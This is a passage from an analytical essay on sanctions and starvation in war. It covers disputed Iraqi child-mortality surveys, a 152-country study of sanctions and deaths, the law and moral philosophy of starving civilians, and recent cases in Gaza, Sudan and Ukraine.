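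That same year Zaidi went back to Baghdad and re-interviewed women in 20 of the 64 neighbourhood clusters, this time with a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer on every team. The teams confirmed nine of the deaths reported in 1995, could not fully confirm 65 others, and found nine new ones. The new data gave an under-5 mortality rate of 38, less than a fifth of the original figure. In 1997 Zaidi returned to 26 women who had apparently withdrawn their reports of a death. Nine said again that a child had died and 13 stood by their withdrawal, while four of the reported child deaths turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths.

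Zaidi partly retracted the estimate in *The Lancet*, the medical journal that had published it. Spagat asked her what had gone wrong, and she guessed that some of the Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened or that fell outside the period. The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* points out that the retraction got almost no press coverage.

### The 1999 survey and the ones that contradicted it

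In 1999 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, ran a much larger survey of about 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq and at least 14,000 in the Kurdish north. The Iraqi government supplied the interviewers for the centre and south, all women who were junior doctors or recent medical graduates, and Kurdish authorities supplied those for the north. An independent panel checked the methods and data and found no problems.

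In the centre and south, the under-5 mortality rate appeared to rise from 59 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling at its 1980s pace. Mohamed Ali and two colleagues analysed the same data and estimated 400,000 excess deaths had the rate stayed at its late-1980s level, and 500,000 had it kept falling. They attributed the deaths to "the Gulf War and its aftermath", not to sanctions alone.

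In the north, by contrast, the rate fell from 128 in 1991 to 68 by 1993. The north had been the poorer region, but it was now doing better than the rest of the country. American officials argued that this vindicated the sanctions, because both regions were under them and only Saddam's part was doing badly. Graham-Brown's explanation, that the north received more aid, is better. The north had about 3.5 million of Iraq's 22 million people, but received two-thirds of the $1.2 billion in foreign relief between 1991 and 1996. This was about $230 a head, compared with little more than $20 a head in the rest of the country.

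After Saddam fell, researchers could survey the whole country without his government's involvement. In 2004 a UN-funded survey of living conditions covered 21,000 households. The number of child deaths seemed so low to its organisers that they sent interviewers back to every household, but it stayed low. UNICEF and the new Iraqi health ministry surveyed 18,000 households in 2006, and a similar survey in 2011 covered about 36,000. All three put the under-5 mortality rate in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000 live births. They showed a slight rise between 1990 and 1991, but no sustained jump.

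| Survey | Who supplied the interviewers | Under-5 rate before | Under-5 rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, all Iraq | Foreign researchers | 43 (1986–90) | 128 (Jan–Aug 1991) |
| 1995, Baghdad | Iraqi government | 41 (1985–90) | 198 (1990–95) |
| 1996, Baghdad follow-up | Mixed teams with foreign supervisors | | 38 |
| 1999, centre and south | Iraqi government | 59 (1990) | 116 (1991), 142 (1998) |
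| 1999, Kurdish north | Kurdish authorities | 72 (1987) | 128 (1991), 68 (1993) |
| 2004, 2006 and 2011, all Iraq | Post-Saddam authorities and UN agencies | | about 40 (1995–2000) |

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted, and they call this "beyond doubt". But nobody has produced an order to falsify the data or a witness who carried it out, and Dyson and Cetorelli can't say whether the data were falsified during the interviews or when clerks entered the results. UNICEF has never released the data.

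The circumstantial case is very strong, though. Spagat compares the 1999 results with a survey published in 2008 that separated the regions. In the north, where Saddam had no power over the interviewers, the two surveys roughly agree, at 68 and 78 deaths per 1,000. In the centre and south, the 1999 survey gives 130 for the mid-1990s and the 2008 survey gives 56.

The later surveys surely missed some deaths. Older women tend to leave out children who died long ago, and the 2004 survey looks too low for the 1980s. But forgetting gets worse with time, so it should have hidden more deaths from the 1980s than from the 1990s and made any rise look bigger. The 1999 survey also gave higher rates for the 1980s than the 2004 and 2006 surveys did, perhaps because it recorded deaths more completely. But if that were the only reason, the gap would have stayed about the same in the 1990s, when in fact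 it roughly doubled.

The Geneva International Centre for Justice rejects all this as propaganda and argues that UNICEF's staff knew the risk of manipulation and guarded against it, but it does not explain the later surveys. The UN accepted those surveys, and in 2009 it raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 years to 70.

Saddam's government, like the German health office in December 1918, had reason to inflate its figures because it wanted an embargo lifted. The invaders later used the inflated figures too. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told the Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 because the invasion had removed Saddam.

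### Should mortality have kept falling?

The sanctions may still have harmed children even though child mortality didn't spike. The rate was falling in most of the world, but in Iraq it stopped falling. Emersberger, a critic who debated Spagat online, compared Iraq with Saudi Arabia, where the rate fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998. He estimated that about 100,000 fewer Iraqi children would have died between 1990 and 2002 if Iraq's rate had kept falling.

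His estimate can be checked against UNICEF's figures, which show Iraq's rate falling by a third in the 1980s, from 69 to 46. Another twelve years at that pace would have brought it to about 28. With roughly 700,000 births a year, a rate stuck at 46 would mean about 85,000 to 100,000 extra deaths, depending on whether 1990 is included. If the rate instead fell slowly to 40, which fits the later surveys better, the number would be closer to 60,000.

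Spagat replied that Iraq had already been falling behind. In 1980 its child mortality was lower than Saudi Arabia's, and by 1990 it was slightly higher. Emersberger answered that Iraq had spent most of that decade at war with Iran and had still cut its rate by a third. Spagat accepts that sanctions are probably one reason for the slow progress, along with both wars against the United States, the war with Iran, the uprisings and Saddam's misrule, but he declines to estimate how much each contributed.

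Dyson and Cetorelli go further and call the sanctions "a very small part" of the disasters that Saddam brought on Iraq. Their surveys rule out a catastrophe on the scale of the 1999 figures, but can't establish that the sanctions' part was very small. Their one good piece of evidence is that child mortality hardly improved after the sanctions ended, and by 2010–15 it was about twice that of most neighbouring countries. If sanctions had been the main thing holding Iraq back, the rate should have started to fall again. But the years after 2003 brought an occupation and a civil war, which could also have kept the rate high. The best reading seems to be that war and sanctions together killed tens of thousands of children, and there is no way to say how many of those deaths the sanctions caused.

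### Bombing and sanctions

The bombing in 1991 badly damaged Iraq's power stations, water supply and sewage works. Children who drink dirty water get diarrhoea, which can kill them even when there is food in the house. Human Rights Watch (2000) considered the decay of the water and sanitation systems crucial to child deaths, alongside shortages of food and medicine. (It also relied on the 1999 mortality figures, so its picture of the scale is too bleak.)

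The bombs caused the initial damage, and the sanctions slowed the repairs. Food imports needed only a notification, but pumps, pipes and generators needed the sanctions committee's approval, and those were among the orders it was most likely to put on hold. Baghdad's water supply fell from 330 litres a day per person in 1989 to about 150 in 2003. Iraq could have rebuilt its waterworks within a few years if it had had its oil money, and it would have had less disease under sanctions if the waterworks had been intact. Many of the deaths would not have happened without both the bombing and the sanctions, so it makes little sense to add up a separate toll for each.

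The Iraqi government also made things worse. It was slow to distribute medical supplies and refused to order special foods for mothers and small children, although UN agencies had urged it to for years. After Saddam's fall, an Iraqi doctor told the journalist David Rieff, in an interview that Spagat quotes, that hospitals had received vaccines with orders not to use them until they had expired. The doctor said officials then brought in television crews and blamed the UN. This is one person's account, but it fits the government's interest in making the suffering visible.

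### Did the sanctions keep Iraq weak?

Supporters of the sanctions argue that they stopped Iraq from rebuilding its military power without another war. Iraq turned out to have no stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in 2003. By 1993 its national income had fallen to less than a fifth of its 1979 level. After 1996 the UN held the money from legal oil sales, and Iraq could not spend it on military equipment or on "dual-use" goods, civilian items that could also be used in weapons. Even the Geneva International Centre for Justice, which calls the sanctions genocidal, agrees that they depleted the army and left Iraq too weak to resist the 2003 invasion.

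Defeat in the 1991 war also weakened Iraq, as did the UN inspectors who spent years dismantling its weapons programmes. The sanctions gave Iraq a reason to let the inspectors in, but not always a sufficient one. In June 1996 the Security Council passed a resolution deploring Iraq's refusal to give them access (reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*).

Saddam's government still made over $10 billion illegally between 1997 and 2002, according to an estimate by the US Congress's auditors cited by the chair of a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives. Smuggled oil accounted for $5.7 billion of that, according to MERIP's *Scandals of Oil for Food* (2004), and the rest came from surcharges on oil and kickbacks on imports. UN investigators later put the surcharges and kickbacks at only $1.8 billion, from about 2,200 companies, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.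 The government also gave secret oil vouchers worth millions of dollars to people who helped it get round the sanctions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Even the auditors' $10 billion, about a sixth of the $64 billion that went through the UN's account, could pay for palaces and security police but not for an army like the one that had invaded Kuwait.

Hunger itself seems to have added nothing to Iraq's containment. Iraq was hungriest before 1997. The Oil-for-Food Programme then improved the food supply, and Iraq still did not rebuild its banned weapons over the next six years. Containment depended on who controlled the oil money. Relief did help Saddam militarily, because the programme's contracts gave him a new source of kickbacks, but these were small next to the sums that the UN withheld from him. If both sides had agreed terms in 1991, Iraqis could have been spared several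 years of shortage with little risk to containment.

The sanctions failed to coerce or topple the government. *Unsanctioned Suffering*, a 1996 report by the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), concluded that six years of sanctions had not loosened Saddam's control. Spagat thinks they probably strengthened it. Rationing is a plausible reason, because a family that depended on the state for flour had more to lose by defying it. The doctor who described the expired vaccines also told Rieff that hospital staff had orders to keep the bodies of dead children until there were enough for a mass funeral, where officials denounced the sanctions. Parents who went along with this got 50 kilos of rice and 50 of flour.

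Saddam used food against his own opponents too. When he pulled his troops out of the Kurdish north, he cut off its funding and imposed his own trade embargo on it, which lasted until 1997. The Kurds also lost their rations from Baghdad. They were under two embargoes, but did better than the south because of foreign aid.

The suffering also reduced support for the sanctions abroad. By 1999 the United States and Britain were struggling to persuade the rest of the Security Council to keep them. This was a serious weakness in a policy that had to last indefinitely to work, and Saddam invented deaths to exploit it.

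### Sanctions and deaths in 152 countries

Iraq is only one case, and an extreme one. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, compared 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. For each age group they estimated an equation of this form:

log of mortality rate = θ × sanctions + β × controls + country effect + year effect + error

The sanctions variable is 1 in years when a country was under sanctions and 0 otherwise. The controls include income, schooling, democracy and war. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect all countries, such as new vaccines. θ is the remaining gap in mortality associated with sanctions.

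Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so higher mortality in sanctioned countries does not by itself show that sanctions caused it. Rodríguez and his colleagues tried to deal with this in three ways. They reweighted the unsanctioned countries to resemble the sanctioned ones. They also checked whether mortality was already rising in the three years before sanctions, and found no significant increase. Finally, they used countries' votes in the UN General Assembly as a source of variation in sanctions with no obvious link to health, since the United States and the European Union rarely sanction governments that vote as they do.

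They found the largest effect among children under five, whose mortality was 8.4 log points (about 9 per cent) higher under sanctions. Mortality among people aged 60 to 80 was about 2.4 per cent higher. The effect of economic sanctions on infant mortality grew with time, from about 6 per cent in the first three years to over 10 per cent after seven. They calculated how many people would have died in each sanctioned country without the effect, and subtracted that from the actual deaths. For sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN, the difference was 564,258 deaths a year in 2012–21 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). Battles killed about 106,000 people a year over the same period.

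The estimated death toll is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It equals 3.6 per cent of deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies about 15.7 million deaths a year there, more than a quarter of all deaths in the world. Applying a small average effect to that many people gives a large number, and the main equation counts a narrow ban the same as a near-total embargo. If sanctions did less harm than average in the most populous countries, the toll would be much lower. The mortality rates are also partly UN estimates built from surveys, and Iraq shows that such estimates can mislead. Rodríguez declares that he runs a consultancy on Venezuela, which is under US sanctions, and has testified as an expert witness in litigation involving the country. This doesn't justify dismissing the work, but it is a reason for other teams to repeat it.

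The most awkward result for Iraq is that UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect at any age. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that their data can't rule out a large effect, and earlier researchers had linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, discusses Iran, which has lived under some of the longest and broadest sanctions anywhere, yet whose life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed. Majdzadeh suspects that families and the health system absorbed the damage through more expensive medicine and interrupted treatment. That may well be true, but it makes the harm very hard to measure.

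Researchers know less about how sanctions kill than about whether they do. One mechanism, the loss of income, resembles Sen's. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of the evidence, describes a study of US sanctions on minerals from guerrilla-held mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where infant mortality rose because mining families lost their income.

Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that children under five made up 51 per cent of all deaths from sanctions since 1970, and that all children up to 15, together with people aged 60 to 80, made up 77 per cent. Very few of them would have been making weapons or serving in an army.

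## May a belligerent starve the civilians who feed or arm its enemy?

For most of history, the law allowed belligerents to starve civilians who supported the enemy. In 1863 the United States army's code permitted commanders to starve unarmed enemies, and as late as 1948 American judges at Nuremberg accepted hunger as a legitimate way to make a city surrender. Treaties now ban starving civilians, and doing so deliberately is a war crime. But the ban is weakest at sea, lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover hunger that a commander foresees but does not intend, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) has never tried anyone for this crime.

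### When the law allowed it

Francis Lieber, a law professor, wrote the Lieber Code for the Union in the American Civil War. It allowed commanders to "starve the hostile belligerent, armed or unarmed" if that brought the enemy's defeat sooner, and to drive back civilians whom the defenders of a besieged town had expelled to save food. Lieber thought hard wars were kinder because they were short. That argument fits starvation poorly, since Leningrad held out under siege for almost two and a half years, and Germany under blockade for four in the First World War.

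The Declaration of London of 1909 classed food as conditional contraband, which protected ordinary grain cargoes from seizure. It did not protect them from a blockade, because a blockading navy could stop every ship whatever it carried. Britain's House of Lords rejected the bill that would have put the rules into effect, and the government abandoned the rule on food in 1915.

*Starvation as a method of warfare*, by RSIL, a Pakistani society of international lawyers, recounts that in March 1919 a commission of the victorious powers listed the "deliberate starvation of civilians" among the violations of the laws of war. The commission was examining the conduct of Germany and its allies. The Allies were themselves blockading Germany at the time and continued for another three and a half months.

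No treaty followed for decades. In *Why Did Starvation Not Become the Paradigmatic War Crime in International Law?*, Nicholas Mulder and Boyd van Dijk find it striking that the ban came so late and still looks so incomplete. Part of the reason must be that the strongest naval powers expected to use blockades again.

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, whose army group had besieged Leningrad. Leeb had approved the use of artillery against civilians who tried to leave the city. The judges said they "might wish the law were otherwise", but ruled that this was no crime because a besieger could lawfully starve a city and drive people back into it. This was in substance the same as Lieber's rule of 1863.

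The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 changed little. Article 23 obliges a state to let medical supplies through to all enemy civilians, but food only to children under fifteen, pregnant women and new mothers. Even this duty lapses if the state has serious reason to fear that the enemy will divert the food, or will gain a definite advantage for its military effort or economy by using the food in place of goods it would otherwise have to provide. Like the similar exception in the San Remo Manual, this one could cover almost any shipment. An occupying army, by contrast, has to feed the population as far as its means allow, and accept relief if those fall short.

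### The ban of 1977

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, prohibits "starvation of civilians as a method of warfare." Lawyers now generally treat the rule as customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the protocol, such as Israel and the United States.

The article also bans destroying, removing or disabling things civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock, food stores and drinking water. The ban applies when the attacker wants to deny people this sustenance. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population* that the reason for denying it is irrelevant. An army breaks the rule whether it burns villagers' crops to kill them or to make them move away.

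There are exceptions for food that feeds only soldiers, for objects in direct military use, and for a state defending its own land. The text of the last one appears in ICRC's *Attacks in case of military necessity*. Here is how they apply to some invented cases:

| What a commander wants to destroy | Lawful under Article 54? |
|---|---|
| A depot of rations that feeds only soldiers | Yes |
| A wheat field that feeds a garrison and the town around it | No, if the aim is to deny the grain as food |
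| An irrigation canal that enemy troops use as a trench | Yes, unless the loss of water is likely to starve civilians or force them to leave |
| Crops on the commander's own national territory, in an invader's path | Yes, if the army still controls the land and military necessity is imperative |
| Crops in occupied enemy territory, during a retreat | No |

Article 54's ban on attacking food has an exception for food that feeds soldiers *solely*. If civilians depend on the same wheat, a commander can't burn it to keep it from the soldiers. For attacks on food, this reverses the reasoning Britain used in 1915 to stop every grain cargo bound for Germany.

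Farmers and munitions workers are both civilians. Under the protocol, civilians lose their immunity from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and most lawyers think factory work does not count. A shell factory is still a lawful target, and workers inside it risk being killed, but the attacker must weigh their likely deaths against the military gain.

The rules on bringing food to starving civilians are weaker. Both 1977 protocols, the second of which covers civil wars, make relief operations depend on the consent of the parties concerned, according to the ICRC's *Rule 55. Access for Humanitarian Relief to Civilians in Need*. The ICRC holds that a party can't refuse consent arbitrarily. In practice, a government that wants to keep food out can delay it by demanding more inspections.

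### Blockades at sea

Additional Protocol I's rules on attacks cover operations at sea that affect civilians on land, but otherwise leave the law of naval warfare unchanged. A government can therefore argue that turning back a grain ship is not an attack on the food supply on land, and that the old law of blockade survives. The reply is that Article 54 bans starving civilians as a method of warfare, and that this includes starving them by stopping their grain at sea. I doubt that many governments would now defend the older position in public, but no treaty has settled the point.

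Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, which is not binding, a blockade is unlawful if its sole purpose is to starve civilians, or if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under its rules, the blockading state must let relief through if civilians run short of food, but it can search the ships and insist that a neutral body supervise distribution.

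The "sole purpose" test is very easy to pass. Britain's blockade in 1917 would have passed it, because Britain wanted to keep copper, rubber and oil out of Germany as well as to make Germans go hungry. Civilians' protection therefore has to come mainly from the other two rules.

Lawyers have already disagreed about how to apply these rules. Israel declared a naval blockade of Gaza in January 2009, and in May 2010 its forces killed nine people aboard an aid flotilla. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council judged the blockade unlawful because it did disproportionate harm to civilians. A second UN inquiry, chaired by the former New Zealand prime minister Geoffrey Palmer, judged it lawful in 2011. They reached different conclusions because the first inquiry treated the blockade and the land closure as one policy, while the Palmer panel considered the naval blockade separately. Gaza had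 no port that could handle cargo ships, so the panel thought the naval blockade had little effect on the food supply.

### Does foreseeing starvation count as intending it?

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, made it a crime to intentionally use starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of what they need to survive, including by blocking relief. The prosecution must prove the deprivation and the intent to starve, but not that anyone died.

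The crime originally applied only to international wars. The World Peace Foundation's *Can we prosecute starvation* (2018) pointed out that every famine at the time was happening in some other kind of war, so the clearest law covered none of them. In December 2019 the court's member states unanimously extended the crime to civil wars, but the amendment takes effect only for states that ratify it.

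The harder question is what intent the crime requires. Suppose a commander surrounds a town that holds 5,000 enemy fighters and 50,000 civilians and lets no food in. He wants the fighters to surrender, and he knows the civilians will starve. On the narrow reading, he is innocent of this crime because he did not want civilians to starve, and their hunger is treated as incidental harm to be weighed against the military gain, as it would be in a bombing. On the broad reading, he is guilty because the Rome Statute's general definition of intent includes results that a person knows will follow in the ordinary course of events.

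The broad reading seems right for a siege. Soldiers have the guns and eat first, so a commander who plans to starve them out is counting on the civilians going hungry before they do. The legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum also challenges the idea that armies need total encirclement to win. He compares siege starvation to torture, because it sets people's bodies against their loyalties until they give way.

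The law on civil wars is also disputed. CCDCOE's *Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population*, from a NATO-accredited research centre, notes that some scholars read the second protocol more narrowly than the first, so that destroying food in a civil war breaks it only if the purpose is to starve civilians. On that reading, a militia that burned crops to drive farmers off their land might escape this particular ban.

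Few starvation cases have reached the courts, so the legal definitions remain unclear. In one of them, a Croatian court applied the 1977 ban in 1997 to convict men who had ordered the shelling of Zadar. *The Crime of Starvation and Methods of Prosecution and Accountability* argues that unclear definitions have in turn fed a mistaken belief that starvation is too difficult to prosecute.

### Farmers and munitions workers

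The law treats both farmers and munitions workers as civilians, but some philosophers think there is a moral difference between them. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's decision in 1956 to honour Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, she argued that an army may attack those who are wrongfully attacking it, along with their supply lines and arms factories. But she thought that people who grow crops and make clothes are only keeping themselves and others alive, and that killing them because their existence is an obstacle is murder.

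In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from workers who make what soldiers need to live, "like all the rest of us", such as bread. On this view, munitions workers share in the fighting to some extent, so an enemy may attack them in their factories but not at home. Farmers do nothing specifically warlike, so an enemy may not attack them at all.

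Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, rejects the distinction between supplying food and supplying weapons in "Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War" (2009). She argues that a starving soldier can't fight any better than an unarmed one, so the type of goods people supply can't determine whether they are liable to attack, meaning that they have lost their right not to be attacked. How much they contribute to wrongful killing, and how responsible they are for doing so, matter more. On her view, most workers contribute too little to forfeit their lives. Her argument also applies only to people who support an unjust war, whereas the law gives both sides the same rules.

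Fabre is right that food can be a military supply. A factory that packs field rations does as much for an army as one that sews its uniforms. But Walzer has a good reply about the farmer, who grew wheat before the war, will grow it afterwards, and mostly feeds people who aren't soldiers. A better line would separate supplying an army from supplying a population that includes soldiers. Article 54 comes close to this by making an exception for food that feeds only soldiers.

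But even if Fabre is entirely right, her argument gives very little support to a hunger blockade. Only particular people are liable, and a blockade can't single them out, whereas a bomb can at least be aimed at a munitions factory. During the First World War, the farmers and heavy-industry workers who most clearly fed or armed the German army were the last Germans to go short of food.

### Applying double effect to a blockade

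Defenders of blockades will say that the civilian deaths are a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, permits such harm if the act is permissible in itself, the person does not intend the harm as an end or a means, and the good is large enough to outweigh it. Walzer added that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves.

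Starving civilians to coerce the enemy clearly fails this test, because a government that hopes hungry people will riot or beg for peace is using their hunger as a means. The Allies' policy in the winter after the 1918 armistice fails for that reason.

Denial is easier to defend on intention, because a navy that wants to slow down shell factories gains nothing from a pensioner's death. If anything it loses, since the dead leave more food for the shell-makers. But because these deaths bring no military gain, denial is hard to defend on proportionality. In the invented country of 100 people, the blockade had no military benefit until workers shared their rations, and by then the others were dangerously short of food.

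Wartime shortages killed roughly 400,000 German civilians. If deaths rose in proportion to lost food, the blockade would account for a fifth to a third of them, or about 80,000 to 130,000 people. The true share is probably higher, since losing food does more harm to people who are already hungry. But nobody has been able to measure how much hunger weakened the German army. Proportionality is supposed to be judged by what planners expected beforehand, so we can't condemn them on hindsight alone. But British planners expected the blockade to work slowly, and an advantage that might take years to arrive is hardly "concrete and direct".

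Walzer's extra condition is the most awkward for a blockader. A navy that wants to stop oil, ore and rubber can inspect food ships and let them through. This helps the enemy, because imported grain lets it send farmhands to the front, but Walzer thinks soldiers should accept that kind of disadvantage. Iraq suggests that the disadvantage can be small, since feeding Iraqis after 1997 didn't let Saddam Hussein rebuild his army.

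Walzer thinks a besieging army must offer civilians a way out. He cites the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who held that an army could surround a city on only three sides, so that people could escape by the fourth. Millions of people in a blockaded country have no comparable way out.

British officials could also blame the German government for civilian hunger, since it did decide who ate. But they could predict that it would feed its army first, as governments at war usually do in a shortage. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians, and the same seems true morally.

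### Gaza

On 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a complete siege of Gaza, with no electricity, food or fuel. In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Gallant and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had committed the war crime of starvation (ICC, *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants*, 2024). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

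The judges concluded that the two men had "intentionally and knowingly" deprived civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity from at least 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024. They found no clear military need for the restrictions on aid, and they attributed Israel's occasional increases in aid to international pressure or American requests. They also relied on a statement by Netanyahu that linked the halt in supplies to the goals of the war. Given this evidence, they did not need to decide whether knowledge alone would be enough.

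The judges treated the conduct as part of an international war, partly because Israel occupies at least some Palestinian territory, so they could apply the original 1998 crime of starvation. They couldn't establish extermination on the material they had, but they found grounds for murder as a crime against humanity because civilians, including children, had died of malnutrition and dehydration.

Israel denies committing war crimes and rejects the court's jurisdiction. In March 2025 its own Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a petition by Israeli human rights groups against the aid restrictions. The judges held that Israel was not an occupying power in Gaza, so the heavier duty to feed the population did not apply, and that the government had not broken its narrower duties on relief. The two courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law.

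The ICC case has since moved slowly:

- In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ruled that the lower judges had made an error of law by not dealing properly with Israel's challenge to jurisdiction, and sent the question back, as JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel's jurisdictional challenge* reports.
- Later in 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrants, according to The New Arab's *ICC judges reject Israel's request to withdraw Netanyahu arrest warrant*. They had already cancelled a third warrant, for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, after credible reports of his death.
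- In December 2025 the Appeals Chamber decided by three votes to two that the prosecutor did not have to notify Israel afresh, so the investigation could continue. JURIST's *ICC appeals chamber affirms jurisdiction to investigate alleged war crimes in Gaza* covers that ruling.

After the December ruling, Just Security, an American law journal, noted that the warrants remained in force and that two challenges were still pending, one over Palestine's legal status and the other a request to disqualify the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The member states have since confirmed Khan's removal after disciplinary proceedings, according to *מסע ציד פוליטי נגד ישראל* in the Israeli newspaper Maariv. In *Netanyahu says his arrest warrant is a 'political shield'*, Moore (2026) reported in July that Netanyahu had accused Khan of using the warrant to protect himself.

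Some of the criticism extends beyond Khan to the court's jurisdiction. Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser of Tel Aviv University argue that Palestine's statehood was unconfirmed when it accepted the court's jurisdiction in 2015, and that it had no governmental authority in Gaza at the time. In their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026), they also complain that the court has never examined the statehood question on its merits. But they consider US sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors incompatible with judicial independence.

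On 9 October 2026 the United States extended those sanctions to the court as an institution and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said the secretary of state, Marco Rubio (quoted in Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). The court called the move an assault on the rule of law. Nobody has arrested Netanyahu, who flew to Washington over several member states in late July. *Obligations, up in the Air?* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) examines that flight.

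The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ordered Israel in January and March 2024 to let aid into Gaza. It issued the orders in a case in which South Africa accuses Israel of genocide, without deciding whether genocide had occurred. In an advisory opinion of October 2025, it stated that Israel, as an occupying power, must ensure that people have food and must not starve civilians as a method of warfare. The opinion does not bind Israel, but it contradicts the Israeli Supreme Court on whether Israel is an occupying power.

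None of the early orders prevented famine. Starting in March 2025, Israel stopped all supplies to Gaza for about eleven weeks to pressure Hamas. In August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the UN-backed system for grading hunger, confirmed famine in part of Gaza. Conditions improved after the ceasefire of October 2025. Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026) reports that in July the IPC credited the improvement to reduced fighting and larger aid deliveries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) adds that child malnutrition had fallen significantly.

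The IPC still counted more than 1.2 million people in severe food insecurity. COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry body that manages crossings into Gaza, rejected the findings. It pointed to the aid delivered and called the method flawed (Halabi 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*).

By autumn 2026 conditions in Gaza were getting worse again. *Famine warnings return to Gaza* (deHahn, 2026) reports that bakeries were closing for lack of flour and that Gaza officials accused Israel of a systematic policy of starvation. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) had also run short of money, and in October it cut food aid by a third. WFP's *Winter Hits Gaza Hard as Food and Shelter Aid Runs Short* puts 1.4 million people, two-thirds of the population, in acute hunger, and attributes this to both the funding shortfall and continued restrictions on access. The present hunger is harder to prosecute than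 the siege of 2023 because a defendant can blame the lack of donor funding.

### Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. The RSF besieged El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, for about eighteen months before taking it in October 2025. It built an earth wall around much of the city, and people there ate animal feed. The IPC confirmed famine in a nearby displacement camp in August 2024 and in El Fasher in November 2025.

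The army has also restricted aid. For months it barred aid agencies from using the main crossing from Chad, arguing that weapons reached the RSF the same way, and the army-led government rejected the IPC's famine findings. The RSF accused the army of using civilians in El Fasher as human shields and claimed to have opened ways out. Each side blamed the other for the June 2025 attack on the UN convoy bound for the city.

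Sudan never joined the ICC, but the court can act in Darfur because the Security Council referred the situation to it in 2005. It's unsettled whether the 2019 amendment that made starvation a war crime in civil wars applies there. Prosecutors could instead charge extermination, a crime against humanity that expressly includes depriving people of food in order to destroy part of a population. The court's first Darfur conviction came in October 2025, for crimes a militia leader committed in 2003 and 2004, and starvation was not among the charges. At that pace, convictions for the siege of El Fasher would take about two decades.

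Sudan also accused the United Arab Emirates at the ICJ of supporting genocide by arming the RSF, which the Emirates denied. The court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it plainly had no jurisdiction.

### Ukraine's food industry

Russia's strikes on Ukrainian food plants are a different kind of case, because Ukraine grows far more food than it eats. *Food terror* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts at least 62 attacks on food plants and warehouses between January and late November 2026, nearly twice as many as in all earlier years of the full-scale invasion combined. The ministry is a party to the war and compiled the list from media and company reports, but many of the incidents are easy to check. On 12 November a drone hit a plant belonging to Kernel, the country's largest sunflower-oil producer, and damaged tanks holding 8,500 tonnes of oil. Kernel shut all eight of its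 oil plants the same day. Two bakery and pasta firms in Kremenchuk were not hit but closed because of blackouts and the threat of more strikes.

Ukraine says these attacks violate Article 52, which protects civilian property, and Article 54. Russia generally says it hits only military targets. The Article 52 charge looks much stronger than the Article 54 one. A sunflower-oil plant is civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and selling oil abroad contributes only money. The United States, unlike most other states, accepts attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort financially.

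Whether Article 54 covers Russia's attacks on the oil depends on their purpose. If the aim is to cut Ukraine's export earnings, Russia isn't attacking the oil for its value as food. A Ukrainian intelligence source claimed in November that the goal was to destabilise the country's food security, which would fit Article 54 much better, but an anonymous source from one side is weak evidence. The 2022 siege of Mariupol would be an easier case. *Global Starvation Governance and International Law* (Kulamadayil, 2024) counts it as a mass starvation campaign. The ICC's 2024 warrants over the bombardment of Ukraine concern the electricity grid.

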